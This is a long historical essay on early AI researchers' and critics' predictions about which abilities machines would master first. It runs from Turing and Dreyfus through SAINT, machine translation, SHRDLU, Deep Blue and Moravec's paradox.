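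The founders didn't agree on the order in which machines would master cognitive abilities. In 1948 Turing expected language to come late, but in 1950 he thought it might come first. The Dartmouth proposal listed it among the problems to start on at once. Newell, Shaw and Simon treated chess as central, and Selfridge and Neisser thought that general problem solving would have to wait for perception. None of them wrote that language would come last. Turing came closest in 1948, when he wrote that learning languages didn't seem feasible for a machine with hardly any body.

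Some of these views are compatible because they concern different questions. Turing was choosing a first project, Newell and his colleagues were describing what success at chess would mean, and Selfridge and Neisser were describing which abilities depend on others. A researcher could agree with Turing that chess is a convenient place to start and with Selfridge and Neisser that work on chess won't lead far without perception.

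Several of them assumed that AI would progress along a single line of abilities. In 1963 the computer scientists Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman opened their anthology *Computers and Thought* by describing intelligence as a continuum, an idea they took from Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California. They placed existing programs at the low end and said that nobody had produced evidence of an insurmountable hurdle further along. On this view, a forecaster can measure how fast programs have moved and estimate when they will reach the next ability.

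Dreyfus reports a similar forecast that Gelernter made in 1960. Gelernter wrote that three years earlier most experts had doubted his geometry program would exist by 1960, and that hardly any would now deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory in another three years. He treated the step from geometry to number theory as about the same size as the step from nothing to geometry. In 1965 Dreyfus reported that the deadline had passed without such theorems. The experts' mistake about geometry had shown that they were poor judges of what programs could do, but it was no guide to how hard number theory was.

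### How far to trust the famous quotations

Several of these statements were meant to win support for a research programme. The Dartmouth proposal was a funding application, and Simon was urging another profession to adopt his methods. Jack Copeland's introduction to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* quotes the logician Robin Gandy, a friend of Turing's, as saying that Turing intended the paper less as a contribution to philosophy than as "propaganda" to make people take thinking machines seriously. Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments and described two of his analogies as "recitations tending to produce belief".

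A statement of this kind can still be sincere. Simon stood by his predictions forty years later, when he no longer needed to raise money. But someone who wants to attract colleagues has a reason to say what might soon be possible and little reason to say which parts will take longest. This may be why so many of the founders' statements give dates without saying in what order AI would master different abilities.

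Later writers also tend to repeat the boldest statements, which make the best stories, and few quote the cautious ones by the same researchers. In 1955 Newell said his proposed mechanisms for chess were so complicated that nobody could predict whether they would work. In 1961 he and Simon described the evidence for their General Problem Solver, a program meant to handle many kinds of problem, as fragmentary. In 1962 Newell wrote that most of the problems of organising such programs remained at least partly unsolved. All three statements appear in Dreyfus's paper, which is best known for attacking the same researchers' optimism.

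The sceptics were sometimes optimistic too. In 1959 Bar-Hillel, who thought fully automatic high-quality translation unattainable, passed on an estimate that a reliable and versatile machine for reading print was about five years away. He offered it as a correction to a colleague who had promised in 1957 to have one in two years. Dreyfus noted in 1965 that the five years had passed and no such machine was in sight. Bar-Hillel based his view of translation on an argument about what translators have to know, but he had no such argument about reading print and relied on the best estimates he had heard.

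Conversable Economist gives a shortened version of Simon's fourth prediction, ending with "or of qualitative statements". Dreyfus quotes the full sentence, which continues "about the characteristics of computer programs". In full, the prediction is a bold claim that psychologists would come to describe the mind as a kind of program. Without the last words, any psychological theory in ordinary prose would fulfil it, so it would already have been true when Simon made it.

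A quotation can show that a person held a view in public on a particular date, and often why, but not how many colleagues agreed. At least one well-known mathematician objected to Simon and Newell's predictions within months. Richard Bellman, who had invented the optimisation method called dynamic programming, wrote to the same journal in March 1958. As Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount, he called it "irresponsible" to say that machines think, learn and create without carefully stating what those words mean for a machine. Bellman also offered forecasters a "Principle of Optimism", quoted by Acquisition Talk: "Never make negative predictions." The advice was a joke, but its logic is sound, because one machine is enough to refute the claim that no machine will ever do something, while nothing can refute the claim that a machine will do it some day. Simon and Newell's predictions could be refuted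 because they set a limit of ten years.

### Dreyfus's four classes of activity

According to Brey (2001), Dreyfus examined the predictions as a consultant to RAND, where his brother Stuart worked as a computer specialist. RAND had hired Dreyfus to evaluate its new AI programme, which Newell and Simon led. He found that in games, problem solving and translation, early programs did something impressive, researchers predicted much more, and then progress slowed. Pattern recognition had no easy early successes, but its results also fell short of the predictions. He argued that the early successes came from tasks that need only explicit steps, and that the difficulties began where people rely on something else.

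Dreyfus named three things that people do and that he believed digital computers can't. People take in information at the edge of their attention without considering each item, separate what is essential in a problem from what is incidental, and leave a word or situation ambiguous until they need to settle its meaning. He sorted activities into four classes, mainly by whether they require these abilities.

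| Class | What defines it | Examples | Verdict on digital computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Associationistic | Meaning and context don't matter | Word-by-word translation, mazes solved by trial and error, learning nonsense syllables | Can do it |
| II. Non-formal | Meaning and context matter, and nobody has made them explicit | Translating a natural language, riddles, recognising varied or distorted patterns | "Totally intractable" |
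| III. Simple formal | Explicit rules, and few enough possibilities to calculate | Noughts and crosses, draughts, proofs in decidable mathematics, reading a typed page | Can do it, and has had its only unqualified successes here |
| IV. Complex formal | Explicit rules, but too many possibilities to work through | Chess, Go, proofs in undecidable mathematics, finding complex patterns in noise | Can do it only to a small extent |

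Dreyfus's classes separate tasks that usually share a name. Translation with a mechanical dictionary is in class I, while translation that depends on understanding is in class II. Reading a typed page is in class III, and recognising distorted patterns is in class II. On his account, it therefore makes little sense to ask when machines will master "language" or "vision" without specifying the task. For the tasks people usually had in mind, though, his classes imply that machines would master draughts first, then chess to a limited extent, and that digital computers would never master real translation.

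Dreyfus kept chess out of class II because its rules are fixed and nothing outside the board matters. But he thought a program would still have trouble judging positions. Whether a piece is in "danger", for example, depends on what defends it, who is attacking and whether either side can force mate. To define those factors precisely, a programmer eventually has to say which pieces are in danger, so the definition ends up either circular or crude. Dreyfus made the same argument about words, whose meaning depends on a context made up of other words. He said people avoid this circularity by making their definitions only as precise as the decision at hand requires.

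The argument about chess has a gap, because a program with a crude definition of danger can still play well if it looks far enough ahead to see the danger result in a lost piece. Dreyfus remarked in a footnote that wherever anyone had compared programs with and without heuristics, including in chess, the ones without had done as well or better. He took this as evidence against Newell and Simon's theory of human thinking, but it was also a reason to expect that faster computers would play better chess without any of the three human abilities, which is largely how Deep Blue later won. The argument about words doesn't have the same gap, since a translator has no later moves to search to find out what "pen" means.

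Dreyfus drew part of his evidence from what chess players said as they thought aloud. One player noticed that his opponent's rook was undefended before he began working through possible moves. Newell, Shaw and Simon had themselves estimated that a player considers far fewer than a hundred positions before moving. Dreyfus concluded that the player hadn't found the rook by checking every piece, even unconsciously. Seymour Papert, a mathematician and colleague of Minsky's at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected to this kind of argument in a long reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (published online by Daily Papert). He thought it a mistake to settle questions about machines by introspection, since being human doesn't feel like being a computer. He was objecting to Dreyfus's arguments, not to his conclusions about chess. The objection is fair as far as forecasts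 go, because a machine might play well by some other method even if Dreyfus described human players correctly.

Dreyfus's verdicts applied to digital computers. He thought progress in classes II and IV would require an entirely different sort of machine, of which the brain was the only known example. He cited Shannon, who had suggested that translation and pattern recognition might need a computer that worked naturally with patterns and "vague similarities". Neural networks fit Shannon's description fairly well, but they run on ordinary digital computers. This counts against Dreyfus's claim about hardware but leaves open his claim that nobody could write down the rules for class II.

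Dreyfus kept the four classes in his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), which added a chapter on the role of the body in intelligent behaviour. He also found it ironic that computers had done best at the "higher" rational functions once considered uniquely human, and badly at pattern recognition, which people share with animals. Moravec later made a similar argument. Dreyfus differed in putting language, along with perception, among the things that had proved hard for computers, even though he allowed that language might be uniquely human.

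In The New York Review of Books, the philosopher Bernard Williams questioned the value of Dreyfus's collection of failures. The early predictions about chess might have been wildly overoptimistic, he wrote, but hearing again that some program had lost was not very interesting. Dreyfus conceded in a letter that listing failures doesn't prove intelligent machines impossible, but replied that intelligence isn't "a piecemeal affair". A computer that answered questions about toy blocks but had no concept of giving, needing or wanting would not be intelligent at all, he argued, and it might be impossible to spell out such concepts for a program. This version of the completeness argument fits badly with his own table, in which machines master some activities and not others. The two are consistent only if success in classes I and III doesn't count as intelligence.

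### Hofstadter on chess and music

In a list of questions and speculations about AI in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter asked whether there would be chess programs that could beat anyone. He answered no. There might be programs that could beat anyone at chess, but they would be generally intelligent, and one of them might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. He gave no date, but his answer implies that no machine will become unbeatable at chess before some machine has general intelligence. This treats chess as what researchers would later call AI-complete. Newell, Shaw and Simon had also connected chess with the core of intellect, but they concluded that a computer champion was ten years away.

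Deep Blue could beat the world chess champion but couldn't talk about poetry, which refuted Hofstadter's prediction. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote that the passage had seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979, though he allowed that hindsight might be deceiving him.

Hofstadter also asked whether a program would ever write beautiful music, and answered "Yes, but not soon." He considered music a language of emotions, so he thought a program would first need emotions as complex as ours, which it could acquire only by making its own way through the world. Until then he expected only forgeries, shallow imitations of earlier music. Simon and Newell had predicted success in music within ten years, and based this on programs that followed the rules of counterpoint. The two sides disagreed about what composing requires, and a good imitation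 of Bach would not have resolved the disagreement, because Hofstadter already considered such imitations forgeries.

Hofstadter has since changed his mind more than once. After Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov in 1996, he told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. His opinion of computers had not risen. In 1981 the composer David Cope had begun work on a program that came to produce pieces in the styles of Bach and Chopin. When Hofstadter presented them in lectures in the 1990s, even trained musicians sometimes mistook them for genuine works by those composers. This troubled him more than chess had, and he worried that music might be shallower than he had believed.

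As late as 2018, Douglas Hofstadter argued in *The Atlantic* that Google Translate processed text without understanding it. In a 2023 interview about language models, he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that AI had advanced far faster than he expected.

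## What happened when researchers tried to build each ability

The founders and their critics based their predictions mostly on what they thought an ability required. Working programs let people test those predictions, such as the expectation that machines would master calculus later than translation. But a program only shows that a machine can do a task in the form its programmers gave it, and they often chose a form that suited the machine.

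### Calculus

Students find integration harder than differentiation because they have no fixed routine to follow. They have to guess which trick will simplify the problem, and sometimes try another. In his 1961 doctoral thesis, supervised by Minsky at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Slagle described a program called SAINT that worked in a similar way.

SAINT first compared an integral with a table of standard forms. If it found no match, it applied steps that always help, such as splitting a sum into separate integrals. If that wasn't enough, it tried steps that only sometimes help, mainly substitutions, and then worked on whichever of the resulting integrals looked simplest. For example, substituting x = sin y turns the integral of x⁴/(1−x²)^(5/2) into the integral of tan⁴ y, and substituting z = tan y turns that into the integral of z⁴/(1+z²). Division splits this fraction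 into z² − 1 + 1/(1+z²), and all three parts are standard forms. Substituting z = tan(y/2) at the second step instead would give a much longer fraction, so a program needs a way to judge which of two integrals is easier.

In *A Heuristic Program that Solves Symbolic Integration Problems in Freshman Calculus*, Slagle reports that his program, SAINT, solved 52 of the 54 MIT problems it attempted, in an average of two minutes each. The result fit Newell and Simon's view that heuristics explain problem solving. It also showed that a skill people need years of schooling to learn may not require a complex program. By 1967 another MIT program, by Joel Moses, used more methods and could solve most of the same problems in under a second each. Neither program had to read a question in English and work out which integral would answer it.

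### Translating Russian

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian into English. An operator who knew no Russian typed in sentences, and the machine printed translations such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) reconstructs the program, which had six rules and a vocabulary of 250 items, counting stems and endings separately. The program translated just over sixty sentences, mostly about organic chemistry.

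Each dictionary entry held one or two English equivalents and a few numerical codes. The codes determined which rule the computer applied and what it looked for in a neighbouring entry. For example, the stem *ugl-* can mean "coal" or "angle", and its code made the program check the ending that followed. The ending *-a* carried the number 222, which selected the second equivalent, "angle". The ending's own code then made the program check the preceding entry for the number 23. The number wasn't there, so the program translated the ending as "of" and put it before the noun, which gave "of angle".

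Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, predicted that machine translation in important fields might be achieved in "five, perhaps three, years". He also estimated that scientific and technical literature in general might need as many as a hundred rules, according to Chemical & Engineering News (1954). But the number of rules was a poor measure of the remaining work, because so much of the work lay in the codes attached to each word. Hutchins found that the team had designed the codes for the non-chemistry sentences specifically for the demonstration. The sentences contained no negatives, questions or subordinate clauses. The dictionary also stored whole verb forms, such as the one for "is determined", so the program never had to work out a verb's ending.

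Garvin (1967), the linguist who devised the rules, explained in *The Georgetown — IBM Experiment of 1954* that the team had isolated a few translation problems and written each rule to deal with one variable. The demonstration was genuine, and with a larger dictionary the program could have translated more chemistry sentences that followed the same patterns. But when Georgetown received money for a full project in 1956, the new team examined the 1954 coding for a few months and abandoned it.

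Ten years after the demonstration, the American agencies paying for this research asked for an independent assessment. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by the engineer John Pierce, published its report, *Language and Machines*, in 1966. The committee defined machine translation as going from a source text to a useful target text without a human translator or editor. It concluded that nobody had translated general scientific text by machine in this sense, and that no such translation was "in immediate prospect". The government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related subjects in ten years.

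ALPAC printed samples from four machine translations of a Russian article on space biology. One system turned guinea pigs into "maritime piglets", and another turned cells of different tissues into "cages of different fabrics". Two systems failed to choose between "onion" and "bow" for a word in a list with wheat, peas, beans and carrots. A human reader chooses "onion" at once, just as Bar-Hillel's reader chooses the playpen. But the onion is an easier case than the pen, because a program that only checked for other vegetables nearby would also have chosen correctly.

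The output was poor but not useless. In one test, people who read unedited machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower than people who read human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Human editing narrowed the comprehension gap to 13% but removed the savings. The Air Force's edited machine translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while outside translators charged $33. The committee also found that the government had more translators than it needed, and said a pressing need might have changed the committee's attitude. Its verdict was therefore partly about whether machine translation was worth paying for, not just how hard it was.

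ALPAC invited readers to compare the four samples with the 1954 output, which was easier to read. Hutchins considers this comparison invalid because the 1954 program was built for its few sentences, while the later systems had to handle whatever an article contained. The comparison does show that a demonstration on selected sentences reveals little about how a system will handle ordinary text. Pierce drew this lesson when he warned that work with "miniature models of language" had proved seriously deceptive.

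The committee quoted Victor Yngve, an MIT researcher who was convinced that fully automatic translation would some day be feasible but thought a machine would first have to understand what it was translating. He said nobody knew how soon researchers could obtain the knowledge this required. The committee itself did not claim that machines would never translate. When Nelson (1967) reported on its findings in *Science*, only a few American institutions still had machine translation projects.

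### Seeing

*The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966) was a plan to use the summer workers at MIT's laboratory to build "a significant part of a visual system". Papert chose the task partly because the workers could divide it into pieces and work independently. People often retell the project as a plan to solve computer vision in one summer, but its goal was narrower than that.

The program was to measure colour and texture at points in a camera image, then group neighbouring points with similar surfaces into regions. It would trace the boundary of each region and describe the boundary's shape. A cylinder, for example, might appear as one smooth convex face next to another with two parallel straight sides. It would then compare these descriptions with a vocabulary of known objects and name the objects in the image.

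The goal for July was to analyse scenes of non-overlapping balls, bricks and cylinders with uniform faces against a plain background. In August the group would move on to objects with complicated surfaces, such as a cigarette packet with writing on it, and then to tools and cups. Papert called these later goals extensions, but printing on a packet undermines the method's first step. The letters and coloured bands break one face into many regions, which the program has to group together. A change of colour may no longer mark the edge of a face, a problem that shadows also cause on plain objects.

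The work continued long after the summer. *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* (Minsky and Papert, 1970) still gave the vision project its own section more than four years later. This suggests that the group had underestimated the problem, but does not show by how much, because the plan set no success rate and the later work may have had more ambitious goals. In a note on *Summer Vision Programs*, Leslie Lamport recalled programming for the project in 1966 but did not remember the document he wrote about it, which he considered of no technical interest.

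### Talking about blocks

Between 1968 and 1970, also at MIT, Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU, a program that discussed a simulated table of toy blocks and moved them with a simulated arm. Winograd (1974), in *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, explained that he had built it on the belief that understanding language requires deep knowledge of the subject. Bar-Hillel held a similar view of translation, but concluded that nobody could supply the knowledge. Winograd was able to supply it himself by limiting the program to a very small world.

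A user told SHRDLU to find a block taller than the one it was holding and put it into the box. The program analysed the sentence's grammar, then turned the phrases into descriptions to check against its list of facts about the table. This let it work out which block it was holding and which others were taller. The word "it" could have meant the held block or the taller one, so SHRDLU chose the more likely meaning and reported its choice to the user. It then had to put down the red block it was holding, pick up a taller blue one and place that in the box.

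Much of SHRDLU's knowledge took the form of procedures. To clear the top of a block, for example, it checked whether anything was there, removed any object it found, and checked again until nothing was left. It kept a record of these steps, so when asked why it had moved a block, it could name the larger task the move belonged to. It also used facts about the scene to settle ambiguities. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" can mean that the pyramid is already on the block, or that the block is in the box. SHRDLU chose the second reading because only that one fitted the table at that moment.

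SHRDLU caused great optimism, according to *SHRDLU, understanding, anthropomorphisation and hindsight bias*, a forum post which argues that it wasn't obvious at the time that researchers were going wrong. That seems fair, because SHRDLU combined grammar, meaning and reasoning in one program, and it could learn a new word such as "steeple" from a definition and then build a steeple. But the published conversation has only 44 exchanges, which Winograd, the program's creator, used to illustrate one feature after another. We can't tell from them how often SHRDLU would have understood a stranger's sentences.

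SHRDLU was hard to extend because its interpretation of each word depended on the rest of its knowledge. For example, one rule allowed only animate things to pick anything up, so a table couldn't pick up blocks. That rule worked in SHRDLU's tabletop world, but elsewhere cranes pick up cars, radios pick up signals and children pick up colds. To handle these uses, someone would have to revise the rule and any others that relied on it. Winograd said that translating something like a newspaper would require building in all the varied knowledge a person brings to the task.

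The variety of facts a program had to handle mattered more than their number. Winograd describes LUNAR, a program by William Woods that answered geologists' questions about Moon rocks. It covered many samples but only a few kinds of information about each, so Woods could add more rocks without extending the program's ability to handle language. Understanding a single newspaper page, by contrast, can require knowledge of elections, illness and football. Winograd later lost faith in the approach, and in 1986 he and Fernando Flores published a book criticising it.

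### Chess

To compare moves without following every game to its end, a chess program searches a limited number of moves ahead and then applies an evaluation function, a formula that scores a position by features such as each side's remaining pieces and the safety of the kings. It values each move by the opponent's reply that leaves the program with the lowest score. Suppose that after move A the opponent can bring the score to +3 or −5, and after move B to +1 or 0. Move A is then worth −5 and move B is worth 0, so the program plays B.

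A program can save a lot of work by skipping replies that can't affect its choice. If it has found that move B is worth 0 and then finds that one reply to move A leads to −5, it can reject A without examining the other replies. Without this shortcut, a program looking six turns ahead, with about 38 legal moves at each turn, has to score about three billion positions. Under ideal conditions, the shortcut lets it look about twice as far ahead for the same amount of work.

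IBM's Deep Blue had special chess chips and could examine up to about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. That was enough to look between six and seven turns ahead without the shortcut and up to about thirteen with it. In May 1997 it played Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in New York and won 3½ to 2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws. Six games are a small sample, and Deep Blue's team could adjust the program between games. But in 2006 the program Deep Fritz beat the next undisputed champion, Vladimir Kramnik, by 4 to 2 on much more ordinary hardware, so the 1997 match isn't the only evidence that a computer could beat a world champion.

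Newell, Shaw and Simon had linked chess with general intelligence because they thought good play required skilful selection of moves. Deep Blue made up for poor selection with speed, so its strong play was not evidence of the general ability they were looking for. Its success showed that there is another way to play as well as human champions, not that the champions play without thinking.

Deep Blue's method also depends on features of chess that most activities lack, so making it a thousand times faster would have improved its chess without bringing it any closer to translating a newspaper. The rules of chess determine every legal move and the position it leads to, and a position's value depends only on who is likely to win. In conversation, nobody can list everything a person might say next, predict exactly how the other person will reply, or score the result.

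### Minsky's explanation

In his 1982 essay *Why People Think Computers Can't*, Minsky asked why programs had managed grown-up tasks before childish ones. Newell and Simon's program proved theorems in logic in 1956. SAINT followed in 1961, and a few years later Daniel Bobrow's program STUDENT solved high school algebra problems. Programs such as Winograd's could not deal with children's building blocks until around 1970. Minsky answered that expert thinking is often simpler than ordinary play. SAINT needed only about a hundred facts, most about algebra and calculus, whereas common sense takes many different kinds of knowledge. Moravec later used evolution to explain a similar pattern.

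Minsky's list leaves out some adult tasks that programs had not mastered by 1982, such as beating the world chess champion and translating a scientific article as well as a professional translator. His explanation accounts for translation, which requires knowledge of whatever the text is about, but not for chess, whose rules fit on a page. Computers took until 1997 to master chess, and their speed mattered far more than the variety of knowledge.

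The tasks on the list were also narrower than their names suggest. Winograd points out that STUDENT treated a phrase such as "the number of customers Tom gets" as a single unknown quantity, so the program couldn't match it to a question about how many people buy things from Tom. SHRDLU had no real blocks to see or grip, which is the part of the task that a small child practises, but it could answer questions with several nested clauses, which a small child can't. It is therefore hard to say whether SHRDLU had mastered a child's task.

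The Georgetown demonstration of restricted translation took place seven years before Slagle finished his thesis on SAINT, which solved calculus problems that MIT had set for students. But the translation systems of the 1960s failed on ordinary articles, so calculus came first if a program must handle ordinary examples that nobody chose to suit it. That standard is more useful to a forecaster than counting any restricted version of a task, though even SAINT's examination problems were all of one kind.

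Different starting dates and hardware limits could also explain part of Minsky's order. Newell and Simon were working on logic by 1955, while MIT's work on robots and blocks began in earnest in the 1960s. Vision also required more from the hardware. An integral takes a few dozen symbols, but a picture of 256 by 256 points in 256 shades takes 524,288 bits. By Hutchins's figures, the IBM 701 used in the Georgetown demonstration could hold only about 442,000 bits in its electronic and drum storage combined. Later machines could store more, but a vision program still had far more data to process than SAINT did. Hardware limits may therefore explain the slow progress in vision as much as the difficulty of seeing does.

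For programs that depended on hand-written rules, translation was harder than calculus. Lack of money can't explain why it fell behind. SAINT was one student's thesis, while translation received $20 million and had several competing teams at Georgetown alone. Faster computers wouldn't have helped those teams work out which facts a program needs to choose between "onion" and "bow", or how to write them all down.

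## The argument that perception and movement come last

Minsky thought programs had solved calculus problems before they could handle children's blocks because calculus requires fewer kinds of knowledge. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, attributed much the same pattern to evolution. In *Mind Children* (1988), quoted in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he wrote that computers can fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that it is "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility.

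Moravec (1991) recalled in *The Universal Robot* that researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and mechanical arms to their computers in the early 1970s. Programs that only reasoned performed about as well and as fast as first-year university students, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. By 1991, two desk-sized computers at Carnegie Mellon ranked among the world's top 100 chess players, but someone had to type in the moves. A machine that could find and move the pieces on an ordinary board would still have been complicated and unreliable.

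### The evolutionary argument

Moravec's explanation has five steps:

1. For hundreds of millions of years, the survival of our ancestors depended on seeing and moving.
2. Over that time, natural selection organised large parts of the brain efficiently for those tasks.
3. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so selection has had little time to organise the brain for it.
4. People judge how hard a task is by how it feels, and a task feels easy if the brain is well organised for it.
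5. Seeing and moving therefore feel easy even though they take an enormous amount of computation, while reasoning feels hard even though it takes little.

Arithmetic was Moravec's extreme case. In 1873 William Shanks published 707 digits of pi that he had spent several years calculating by hand, and every digit after the 527th was wrong. In 1989 a new computer calculated more than a billion digits in a few months. Moravec estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in very narrow areas of rational thought such as chess, and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving in the real world.

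These estimates predict which abilities machines will master first only if a machine needs about as much computation as the brain does for the same task. Engineers can sometimes avoid some of that computation. A person judges distance largely by comparing what the two eyes see, which takes a lot of processing, but a robot can measure it directly with a laser. Stanford's robot project was doing this in the early 1970s.

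Moravec also put common sense among the things computers did a million times worse than people. He wrote that a medical program of the time might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles. Working out that bicycles don't get infections takes reasoning that no one-year-old can do. His grouping therefore puts a few narrow kinds of reasoning on one side and nearly everything else, including common-sense reasoning, perception and movement, on the other.

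### Every person a grandmaster

Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, made the same observation in *Nature* fifteen years before *Mind Children*. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973), he wrote that robotics looks like the simplest field researchers had attempted but is really the most complex. An amateur chess player can see that grandmasters play with a depth he lacks. But everyone is a grandmaster at finding their way around and at putting things together by hand and eye, without knowing it, so people assume these tasks are as simple as they feel.

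Michie's explanation was practice rather than evolution. He argued that people have spent most of their waking lives practising these skills and no longer notice most of what they know. The two explanations lead to different predictions about language, which people also practise from infancy but which evolved much more recently than walking. If constant practice hides a skill's difficulty, then talking, like walking, should seem easy to people and be hard for machines. If evolutionary age is what matters, talking should be much easier for machines than walking.

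To show how much knowledge a robot needs, Michie described a toy problem by his colleague Robin Popplestone. A robot hand that can't see or feel operates in a world with two places, "here" and "there". It can pick up a random object from the place where the hand is, let go, or move to either place. Everything "here" is red, and the robot has to get something red to "there". The solution is to let go of whatever it is holding, go "here", pick something up and go "there".

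To find this plan by logic, a program needs facts that no person would think to mention, such as that an object can't be in two places at once and that a held object is wherever the hand is. It also needs statements of what each action leaves unchanged, such as that letting go of an object doesn't move the others. Three actions and three kinds of fact (where things are, what the hand holds, what colour things are) give nine combinations to cover, while 100 actions and 1,000 kinds of fact give 100,000. Michie reported that statements of this kind made automatic deduction unworkable even for the toy problem.

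But the robot hand is blind and its world is imaginary, so the problem involves no perception or dexterity. The program failed at reasoning about everyday actions. A real robot arm at Stanford could already assemble a car's water pump from a gasket, six screws and two main pieces, using mechanical feedback and no camera. Michie's examples therefore support his claim that robotics is deceptively hard, but they don't show that the difficulty lies in seeing and moving.

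Moravec had earlier used evolution to argue for a different conclusion, that moving around is what leads to intelligence. He made this argument in his doctoral thesis on a robot vehicle, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (Moravec, 1980). No plant or stationary animal has eyes that form images or a complex nervous system, while mobile animals developed both several times. Most molluscs are slow, nearly blind shellfish, but their fast relatives the octopuses have good eyes and large brains. He described a filmed octopus that probed a corked fishbowl with a lobster inside, then pulled out the cork and ate the lobster. The last ancestor that octopuses share with us was a kind of worm with a few neurons, so their intelligence evolved separately from ours.

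Moravec's comparison of animal groups is a reason to build mobile robots first, because an animal or machine that moves meets many different situations and needs general methods to deal with them. It doesn't imply that moving is harder than reasoning. Moravec said only that mobility "perhaps" marks one route to intelligent machines, and a few animal groups are not enough evidence that it is the only one.

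### Brooks's timeline

Rodney Brooks, who led the mobile robot group at MIT, used evolution to draw a conclusion about language. Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, listed when different forms of life appeared:

| Development | Years ago |
|---|---|
| Single cells | 3.5 billion |
| Fish and other vertebrates | 550 million |
| Mammals | 250 million |
| Primates | 120 million |
| Humans in roughly their present form | 2.5 million |
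| Agriculture | 19,000 |
| Writing | under 5,000 |
| Expert knowledge | a few hundred |

Rodney Brooks concluded that language, problem solving and reason are "all rather simple" once a creature can sense its surroundings and move around in them well enough to survive and reproduce. He considered sensing and moving much harder because evolution had spent most of its time on them. He repeated this evolutionary timeline in *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991).

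The timeline shows when abilities appeared, which is only weak evidence of how hard they are to build. By its dates, humans have existed for less than half of one per cent of the time since the first vertebrates. But more than four-fifths of the history of life had passed before there were any vertebrates, and for most of that time life consisted of single cells. If time spent were a good measure of difficulty, the chemistry of the cell would be the hardest problem, and robot builders don't have to solve it. Evolution can also be slow because a change brings little advantage, or because the right mutation is rare.

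Other people have drawn different conclusions from the same dates. One is that language came last because it is the hardest thing evolution has produced, so machines should master it last too. Another, which Brooks discusses, is that symbols were the crucial invention because evolution sped up once they appeared, so AI researchers can start with symbols and skip the slow earlier stages. He replied that mobile robots built around symbols performed worse than robots that connected sensing directly to action. That is a good reason not to control a robot with symbols alone, but it doesn't show whether a program that never has to move could start with them.

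Brooks's own robots show how much the difficulty of movement depends on the task. Two toy cars, Tom and Jerry, each had three infrared sensors at the front and one at the back. They avoided obstacles, wandered about and followed moving objects, and their whole control program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates. If the milestone is moving around without bumping into things, machines reached it with almost no computation. Herbert, a far larger robot with an arm, had 24 processors and 30 infrared sensors.

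Brooks also thought language was easy only for a creature that could already sense and move. He agreed with Moravec that perception and movement are the hardest abilities to build, but if he was right about language, machines would have to master both before language.

Moravec expected AI to master some physical skills last, but he expected conversation to come just as late. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) pictured human abilities as a landscape being covered by a rising flood of computing power. Arithmetic and rote memory are in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and "social interaction" on the highest peaks. Once the flood covers the peaks, he wrote, machines will be able to interact as intelligently as any human on any subject. People who cite Moravec's paradox to explain why machines learned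 to talk before they learned to do housework are therefore going beyond what he predicted.

In a published exchange about the essay, the economist Robin Hanson questioned whether most programs were held back by a lack of computing power. Chess and speech recognition had improved along with computer speed, he said, but many researchers had deliberately chosen other problems, where they thought progress was limited by how much a program knew. If they were right, some abilities require knowledge as well as computation, and faster computers alone won't be enough to master them. Moravec answered that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous amounts of both knowledge and computation.

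### Which tasks people compare

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (January 2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has ever tested the paradox. Testing it would mean rating how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI, then plotting the two ratings against each other. He thinks the pattern appears because researchers neglect tasks that are easy for both or hard for both.

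An invented example shows how. The difficulty ratings below run from 1 (very easy) to 10 (very hard).

| Task | For people | For machines | Do AI researchers discuss it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling which of two pictures is brighter | 1 | 1 | Rarely |
| Playing noughts and crosses | 2 | 1 | Rarely |
| Predicting share prices | 9 | 9 | Rarely |
| Reading an undeciphered script | 10 | 10 | Rarely |
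| Folding a shirt | 2 | 8 | Often |
| Playing football | 3 | 9 | Often |
| Multiplying ten-digit numbers mentally | 8 | 1 | Often |
| Finding a phrase in a million pages | 9 | 2 | Often |

Correlation ranges from −1, where one set of ratings falls steadily as the other rises, to 1, where the two rise together perfectly. Across all eight tasks the correlation is about 0.25, so tasks harder for people tend to be slightly harder for machines. Across only the four tasks that researchers often discuss, it is about −0.95. Someone who saw only those four would conclude that people and machines have opposite strengths.

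The example shows only that selection could have created the paradox. The figure of 0.25 depends on which tasks the table includes. Adding a great many tasks as trivial as comparing brightness, for example, would raise it to nearly 0.67.

There is no natural list of "all tasks" to sample from. A fair test would need a list drawn up for another purpose, such as a record of everything a group of people did in a day.

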